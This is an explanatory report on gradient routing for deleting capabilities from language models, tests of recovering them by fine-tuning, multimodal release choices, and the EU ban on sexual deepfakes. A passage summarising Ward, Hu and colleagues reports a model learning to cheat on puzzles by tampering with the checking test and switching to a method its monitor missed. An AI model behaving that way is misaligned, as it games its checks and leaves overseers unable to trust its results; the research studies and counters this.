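compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the curve for virology is L(s) = 8·s^(−0.1) and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, ending with a loss of 3.18. After the developer deletes the virology module, the GRAM model has a loss of 3.35. The baseline had that loss at step

(8 / 3.35)¹⁰ ≈ 6,000

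so the compute ratio is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.60. The loss is only 5 percent higher, but the model predicts virology text no better than the baseline did after 60 percent of its training. A good method gives a low ratio for deleted domains, called the forget score, and a ratio near 1 for everything else.

Much of a model's early progress on virology papers comes from learning grammar and common words, which it can also learn from other text. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper therefore scores well above zero, so a forget score of 0.60 does not mean that 40 percent of the facts are gone.

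The compute ratio also shows why GRAM updates the core on some specialist batches. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied the share of these batches that updated the core. Raising the share from zero to 100% raised the score on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97, because the core benefited from the additional data. It also raised the forget score from 0.69 to 0.89, because the core learned more of what the developer wants to delete.

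### Comparison with filtering and unlearning

The tests on children's stories used models with 26 million parameters and treated four topics, including alien encounters, as removable. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five other methods, three of which appear in the table below. For filtering, they trained one model without the four topics and four more that each kept a single topic. For adapters, they trained a model without the four topics and then fitted a small set of additional weights for each topic. MaxEnt, a form of post-hoc unlearning, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

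| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topic | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to filtering in every column. The adapters removed more but were worse at ordinary stories, so some of the apparent forgetting probably reflects a weaker model. Fine-tuning restored almost everything MaxEnt had removed.

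The 800-million-parameter models were trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens in each of four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. GRAM and the adapters again performed about as well as filtering on ordinary, kept and deleted material. With its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 in that domain. GRAM produced all five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five. MaxEnt seemed to remove knowledge of the domains, but fine-tuning mostly restored it.

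The largest difference between the methods appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled data as ordinary, while GRAM ran and trained the core and all the modules on it. GRAM's forget score was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives, and its score on ordinary data was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. These results fit the absorption account, which the team has not tested directly. The team also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results, so developers can't assume that one design will work regardless of label quality.

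The last set of experiments used models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for the larger ones. Deletion removed more in larger models, whether the method was GRAM, adapters or filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mostly general language even from specialist papers, while a large one learns more that is specific to the domain. The evidence is weakest for the 2-billion and 5-billion models, which they trained only once. They also changed how the 5-billion model combined gradients without adjusting how often it saw specialist data, and its score on the kept domain was higher than they had intended.

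### How hard did they try to recover the capability?

To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from the deleted domain. That is about half a million tokens, or 1.3 percent of what the 800-million-parameter model would have been trained on in that domain. They allowed up to 200 passes through the sample and kept the best result.

They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the capability, even in a filtered model. The test also became easier to withstand as the models grew, because the sample stayed at half a million tokens. Based on the proportions of the training data, that was about a fifth of each domain's data for the 50-million-parameter model but only 0.2 percent for the 5-billion-parameter model. Larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but some of that improvement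 may come from the fixed sample size, which would not limit a real outsider.

This budget would be very small for image output. 512 passages of 1,024 tokens contain as many tokens as 512 pictures in Chameleon's format. Chern and colleagues used 5,859 pictures to restore Chameleon's image output, and the teams that attached new generators to frozen models used tens of millions. A developer would need a much more demanding test than the one for GRAM to learn whether image output could be restored after its module was deleted.

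### Limits of the evidence

Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a capability that overlaps with one the developer wants to keep. For example, much of the biology behind vaccines is also useful for making a virus more dangerous. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, a good but incomplete guide to what the models can do for a user.

Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of frontier models. Even Emu3.5, an open-weight multimodal model, has nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Roland and colleagues add that the method would complicate a production training system, which developers may want to avoid.

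They also don't know how post-training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, would affect the separation. It could move a capability back into the core or strengthen the division. Ward, Hu and colleagues offered some indirect evidence in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles where it could cheat by tampering with the test that checked its answer. A monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned another method and used it on about 26 percent of attempts.

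With gradient routing, attempts flagged by the monitor updated only a removable adapter. After Ward and colleagues deleted the adapter, the model almost never cheated in any of the three ways, and its puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before the training. Routing can therefore work during post-training. But the model mostly learned to cheat during that phase, and its original weights stayed frozen, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary post-training would undo a separation learned earlier.

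### Would the method work for images or speech?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses gradient routing to remove image or speech output. Whether it would work can therefore only be inferred from the text experiments and from related work on multimodal models.

Accurate labels are an advantage in separating image output. A classifier that decides whether a web page contains dangerous biology makes mistakes, but a developer always knows which tokens in a training sequence belong to a picture the model has to generate. The closest text experiment is probably Shilov and colleagues' removal of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. Spanish has many tokens of its own, as an image vocabulary does, and the researchers knew the language of every story. When they deliberately mislabelled some stories, routing removed Spanish more thoroughly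 than filtering did, but the model was worse at English.

Exact labels also make filtering easier, since a developer can train without any image generation. With perfect labels, routing loses the large advantage it had in the half-labelled test. It would still produce two versions of the model from one training run, the full one for the developer's own service and one without the generation module for release.

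As with Mixture-of-Transformers branches, the labels would have to mark the task as well as the kind of data. They would also have to apply to individual tokens, because a training document may require a model to generate a picture and then answer a question about it. GRAM gives each batch one label, but Cloud and colleagues have already routed text token by token, so token-level labels seem feasible.

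A Mixture-of-Transformers generation branch already does part of this, but the image loss still trains the text branch through attention. A developer could multiply the gradient that reaches the text branch by a mask:

∂L(image)/∂W(text) → m · ∂L(image)/∂W(text)

With m = 0, the published branch would learn nothing from image generation, so that training would give an outsider no head start. The branch would also miss any improvement in understanding that generation can bring, such as the higher geometry scores in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Letting a fraction of the updates through, as GRAM does, would be a compromise.

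Shared visual knowledge is the main obstacle. A model that answers questions about photographs has to know what a camel looks like and how a person holds a guitar, and the same knowledge helps it draw them. The core would learn this from image input no matter how strictly the developer routed the generation data. At best, gradient routing would produce something like a model that never learned to generate images, and Pan and colleagues attached a good image generator to such a model. Routing could remove the extra help that generation training would give someone rebuilding image output, but it could not make rebuilding harder than it already is for an ordinary model with image input.

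Overlap could also damage the released model. If the removable module learned visual features that the model also uses to understand images, deleting the module would make the model worse at interpreting pictures, much as deleting the virology neurons hurt performance on ordinary text. Training on image input with the module switched off should reduce this risk.

Speech output would probably be somewhat easier to separate. But a model that accepts speech has to recognise accents, emotion and timing, and some of that knowledge would help an outsider train a new voice.

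### The closest multimodal experiments

*Rosetta* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose layers resemble GRAM's. Each layer adds the output of a feed-forward network shared by all tokens to the output of smaller networks, which are grouped separately for text, images to be interpreted and images to be generated. A developer could delete the networks for image generation, but the paper reports no such test. The shared network and the attention weights also learn from image generation. During training, the team removes only the part of a new task's gradient that opposes the direction of earlier learning. This protects old abilities, but the shared weights can still learn anything about image generation that does not conflict with those abilities.

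The team also trained a version without the shared network. Its score on MMBench, a test of image understanding, fell from 50.6 to 49.2, and its FID for generated images rose from 34.2 to 36.1 (lower is better). These differences are small, though Liu and colleagues call them a severe penalty. A developer who wants to remove image generation later might therefore be able to separate these parts of the network more strictly with little loss in performance, although this version still shared attention.

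*Beyond Layers* (2026) reports that in Show-o and Janus-Pro, image generation and understanding conflict at only some positions in a picture. Its method removes only the conflicting part of the generation gradient at those positions. This helps train a better unified model, but it would not concentrate image generation in one set of weights, because two tasks can share weights without conflict.

Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues (2026) route gradients by modality in *MOSAIC*, but for inputs rather than outputs. Their model classifies everyday Japanese conversations, and each kind of input has its own attention heads and feed-forward weights. Averaged over four tasks, it scored 7.4 points higher than a model that mixes the inputs, with 72 percent fewer parameters in the backbone. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each kind of input contributes by setting its part of the model's internal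 vectors to zero. This is close to deleting a module, but the model outputs only category labels, so the experiment does not show whether a backbone would lose the ability to generate images or speech.

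## Should release safety influence the choice of architecture?

Release safety is a good reason for some developers, though probably only a minority, to choose a separable architecture. It is a strong reason when a developer expects its image or speech generator to be much better than any public one and outsiders could not cheaply replace it. For most other developers, the choice between separate and shared weights makes little difference to what someone misusing the model can do.

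Roland and colleagues argue for something similar in text models. They say developers face an all-or-nothing choice, because releasing a model exposes its dangerous capabilities and withholding it forfeits the useful ones. Their solution follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions a task requires. Their models handle only text, so the argument below for image and speech output is reconstructed from evidence about multimodal models.

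### Open weights cannot be recalled

A company can act against misuse of a generator that runs on its own servers, but not against misuse of weights that people have already downloaded. A developer who holds back a harmless generator can publish it a few months later, but nobody can take back a harmful one once it is published. This is a reason to publish less at first when the risk is uncertain.

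How much this matters depends on what the release would add to existing tools. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3 percent of tools, evidently from a larger sample, had any moderation. Another generator of the same quality would hardly help someone who wants such pictures.

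The existence of substitutes is a weaker excuse for releasing a generator that is clearly better than the public ones. If every developer uses this excuse, each release also helps justify the next. Ten companies could each publish a slightly better generator because the previous one was nearly as good, and together make convincing fakes much easier to produce.

### Architecture comes before the release decision

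Before the main training run, a developer decides which weights will process which tokens, but learns how good the generator is only afterwards. The law can also change in the meantime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which bans certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, was published on 24 July 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, 131 days later. A developer halfway through training a fully shared model in July would probably have had to repeat much of the training to separate the model's image output by then.

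However, a developer that plans for separation by keeping two sets of weights gives up some simplicity, even if the generator turns out to be harmless. Meta gave an engineering reason for Chameleon's shared design, saying that a unified approach made the model easier to design, maintain and scale.

Lower quality is a less convincing objection, because Wu and colleagues' small model did at least as well overall with a removable image branch as with shared weights, though much larger systems may behave differently. The additional weights are a serious drawback for a model that has to fit on a laptop. For speech, a separate generator has few drawbacks unless the model has to listen and talk at the same time.

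### Release, delay or host

After training a separable model, a developer can publish all of it, or publish the backbone and either delay the generator or offer it only through the developer's own servers. With a shared model, the developer can publish or host the whole model but cannot cleanly divide it.

Delay is a form of staged release, in which a developer publishes a system in steps and learns from each one before taking the next. Meta left open a later release of Chameleon's image generation model when it said it was not releasing the model "at this time", but outsiders made image generation available themselves a few weeks later.

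A separable design would have made it harder to restore the withheld output, but it cannot guarantee a long delay. If a developer plans to withhold a component for a year and a replacement appears after two months, the delay lasts only two months. The developer cannot recall the backbone's weights after release, so every later improvement in public generators makes the model easier to complete.

Cheap rebuilding therefore limits the value of having these options, and delay is most useful for a generator that outsiders would struggle to match.

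### A missing generator can make a model look safer than it is

A model that only writes text can still contribute to harm involving images or voices. For example, it can write the script for a fraudulent phone call and adapt it to the victim's replies while a public text-to-speech program speaks the lines. Removing an image or speech generator also does not reduce risks that come from text alone, such as help with cyberattacks.

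If a developer tests only the published files, the tests will find no image output, however easily an outsider could add it. Roland and colleagues' recovery test, which fine-tunes a model before measuring what it has forgotten, suggests a better approach. The developer could attach the best public generator to the stripped model, train the connection with a realistic budget, and test the combined system. It could then report the budget along with the result, so that readers would not take a negative result as proof that nobody can add image output.

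This is a good objection to careless claims about stripped releases, but it gives developers little reason to avoid separable architectures, because they can run the same test on any architecture.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

The ban adds two entries to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The first entry covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for the Swedish digital-rights group Femte juli, that this entry extends to fictional characters.

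Speech generators fall within the first entry because it includes audio, and under the regulation's introductory recitals a credible imitation of someone's voice counts as realistic. The ban doesn't cover an ordinary cloned voice used for fraud, though other laws may apply. It also doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, or nude images that don't depict an identifiable person, unless they are child sexual abuse material.

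#### Who has to comply?

The European Union binds providers, who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and deployers, who use them. A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

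A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make prohibited material. Someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to draw landscapes does nothing wrong, and neither does someone who gets a prohibited image by accident.

Alexandersson says the rules also apply to private individuals, and to companies outside the EU if people use their services in the EU. The claim about private individuals is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A private person who makes such images may still break criminal law, which the ban leaves in force.

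#### What safeguards does the ban expect?

The regulation's recitals give examples of suitable safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for reporting and acting on misuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent production of the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification.

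Few of these measures work well for open weights. Filters usually run as separate programs, which anyone with a copy of the model can leave out, and a developer cannot detect abuse on someone else's computer. Data cleaning and refusal training change the weights, so their effects remain after a download. But Roland and colleagues note that refusal training leaves the capability intact, so people who try to bring it out may succeed.

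A developer that has published weights can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. The recitals make some allowance for this. When people report a way around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released, for example as open source.

#### Would leaving out a generator matter?

The regulation does not specify whether leaving out a generator counts as a safeguard. But its list of safeguards is not exhaustive, and without a generator the system cannot produce images or audio. A release without the generator would therefore probably fall outside the ban, at least if adding one required significant technical modification.

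The status of a suppressed generator is less clear because the regulation's operative provision does not define "significant". A mask that a user can remove with one line of code would hardly count as a barrier. Chameleon's damaged output rows are a borderline case, since restoring them took training, but only about four GPU-hours. Attaching a new image generator to a frozen model, which takes thousands of GPU-hours, looks much more like significant modification. If regulators accept this reading, withholding a generator would give a developer better legal protection than suppressing it.

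Even withholding a component might matter little if it were easy to replace. If a developer left out a detokenizer that anyone can download elsewhere, reconnecting it might take a few lines of code. The effort needed to restore image output seems more relevant to the legal test than the number of missing files.

It is also uncertain whether the ban covers publishing weights on their own. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. Alexandersson considers the question unclear, although he points out that the Act's usual exemption for open source does not apply to prohibited practices. He thinks the ban may apply to someone who modifies a general-purpose model and offers a finished system for making prohibited material. The recitals mention open-source releases, which suggests that legislators expected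 the ban to cover at least some of them.

The Commission may settle some of these questions. It has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For now, a developer can reasonably expect withholding to help under the ban, but should not rely on it as a complete defence. A provider can still keep a generator in the release if the safeguards are adequate, and the ban's recitals say that it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, video or audio.

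#### How effective is enforcement?

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. These are large sums for an established developer, but they may do little to deter someone running an anonymous website outside the EU.

Early evidence suggests that the people most intent on misuse are the hardest to reach with regulation. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

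*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how such sites affect politicians. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and classed 50 members, 46 of them women, as affected by deepfake pornography. The 50 include members whose name or portrait was only linked to an undressing tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The researchers want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. Their findings suggest that withholding a generator would prevent little of this harm, because the sites already have working tools.

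### Other ways to limit misuse

A developer worried about a generator has alternatives to a separable architecture. It could train a second model without the generator, filter harmful material from the generator's training data, keep the whole model on its own servers, or release nothing.

| Approach | What people can download | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a separable generator | The rest of the model | One training run serves both the open release and the private service | Outsiders may replace the missing part |
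| Train a second model without image or speech output | The second model | It contains no residue from generation training | A second training run, and outsiders can still attach a generator |
| Filter the generator's training data | The whole model | Users keep ordinary image output | Fine-tuning can add the missing material |
| Host the whole model | Nothing | The developer can monitor use and fix mistakes | Users can't inspect, adapt or run it themselves |
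| Release nothing | Nothing | Nobody can misuse the model as long as it stays private | Nobody outside benefits from it |

Training a second model is a reasonable alternative to a separable architecture when a developer needs only a full model and a text-only one. Roland and colleagues object that training separate models becomes prohibitively expensive at the frontier, because a company needs one for each combination of capabilities. But this developer needs only two, and the open one can be much smaller. Google's Gemini and Gemma are separate models of this kind.

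Unlike withholding image output, filtering the training data leaves that output in the release and tries to remove only the harmful part. A developer can delete sexual images before training, and the EU ban names data cleaning as a possible safeguard. However, outsiders can still fine-tune the model on such images or distribute a small add-on trained on them. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing voice cloning, because models learn to imitate voices from ordinary recordings of many speakers, and a fraudulent call can use ordinary sentences.

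Hosting gives the developer the most control, but it doesn't prevent every failure. According to UA.News, the outrage that led to the EU ban began when the Grok chatbot on X, a hosted service, briefly let people make sexualised images of real people. The company could at least change its service, which it could not have done with downloaded copies.

Hosting also has drawbacks for people who use open models. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta, after years of publishing Llama weights, made its Muse Spark model available through its website and app, with an interface for selected partners. Many developers had built projects on Llama, and the article calls the change a significant loss for them. Muse Spark outputs only text, so safety concerns about image or speech output don't explain why Meta hosted it. Meta later published the smaller Muse Glimmer, which restored some of what those developers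 had lost.

Releasing nothing makes sense if the backbone itself is dangerous and the developer doesn't trust its own controls. It is a poor response to a risk that comes only from the generator, because the developer can release the rest of the model and either host the generator or leave it out.

These approaches work best together. A company could clean the generator's data, publish the backbone and host the generator behind filters. The chief practical advantage of a separable architecture over the alternatives is that it allows this combination with one main training run.

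### Choosing an architecture

A developer can work through the decision in five steps, four of them before training begins:

1. Name the misuse that matters and the quality it requires. A voice for a scam call, for example, only has to sound right over the phone.
2. Compare the generator it expects to build with the best public one at that task. If the public one is good enough for the misuser, choose the architecture for its quality and cost.
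3. Work out which encoders, codes and layers the release must contain, and how cheaply outsiders could use them to rebuild the missing part. If rebuilding would be cheap, plan to host the whole model or train a second one.
4. Estimate whether separability is worth its cost.
5. After training, remove the generator, attach the best public substitute, and test the result. Then decide whether to release, delay or host the generator, and review the decision as public models improve.

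A simple formula can help with the fourth step. Let

- q be the probability that the developer will eventually want to publish the model without its generator,
- v be the value of that release to the developer,
- m be the cost of training a second, equally useful model without a generator,
- k be the extra cost of a separable design, including memory, engineering and any loss of quality.

If a shared model turns out to have a generator that is too risky to publish, the developer can give up the open release and lose v, or train a second model and pay m. It will choose whichever costs less. A separable design avoids that loss with probability q but costs k in every case, so

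expected gain = q · min(v, m) − k.

Potential harm to other people affects q, because a developer that takes misuse seriously is more likely to withhold a dangerous generator. The formula applies only if withholding would work, so the second and third steps come before it.

#### Aldine, with a generator far ahead of public ones

Aldine, a hypothetical company, sells product photography. It expects its next model to turn a single snapshot of a person into images that even the person's friends would believe are real, something no public generator can do. It also wants to publish the model's image understanding, because outside developers build useful tools with it.

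Aldine worries that people will make fake images of real people, which its generator would make much easier. The company plans a separate branch for generated images, a private autoencoder, and separate entry layers for noisy images, so that nothing in the public files shows how the generator represents a picture.

Aldine values the open release at $10 million and estimates that a second model would cost $4 million. The separable design would cost an extra $500,000, and Aldine sees a 40 percent chance that it will want to hold the generator back. The expected gain is

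0.4 × $4 million − $0.5 million = $1.1 million.

The design would be worth its cost at any probability above 12.5 percent.

After training, Aldine removes the branch and gives a test team 5,000 GPU-hours to attach a public generator to the backbone. The combined system's pictures are no more convincing than those the public generator makes alone, so publishing the backbone adds little risk from images. Aldine also tests the backbone for dangers in its text output, then publishes it and hosts its own generator with prompt filters and a way to report abuse. If the team had come close to matching Aldine's generator, the company would have had to reconsider publishing the backbone.

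Aldine reviews the decision every six months. If a public generator matches Aldine's, withholding will no longer do much to prevent misuse, and Aldine may want to publish its own. The company would still need safeguards that satisfy the EU ban, because the ban makes no exception for systems whose capabilities are available elsewhere.

#### Perch, with an ordinary generator

Perch, a hypothetical laboratory with eight employees, is building an open model that writes illustrated worksheets for schools. It expects the model's pictures to be about as good as those of free image generators. It plans to use shared weights and a public image tokenizer, because a small team can maintain one backbone more easily than two.

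A misuser would gain almost nothing from Perch's generator. Withholding the decoder would not help either, since anyone can download the same one. Perch sees only a 5 percent chance that it will want to publish the model without image output, mainly because the final EU guidelines might demand safeguards that a small laboratory can't provide. It values a text-only release at $1 million, puts the cost of a second model at $400,000, and expects a separable design to add $50,000. The expected gain is

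0.05 × $400,000 − $50,000 = −$30,000.

Perch should therefore keep the shared design. It would do better to spend the $50,000 on removing sexual images from its training data, training the model to refuse requests for them, and testing whether a few hours of fine-tuning can undo that work. If fine-tuning does undo it, and the guidelines treat such fine-tuning as an insignificant modification, Perch can publish a smaller text-only model and offer the illustrated version through its own website.
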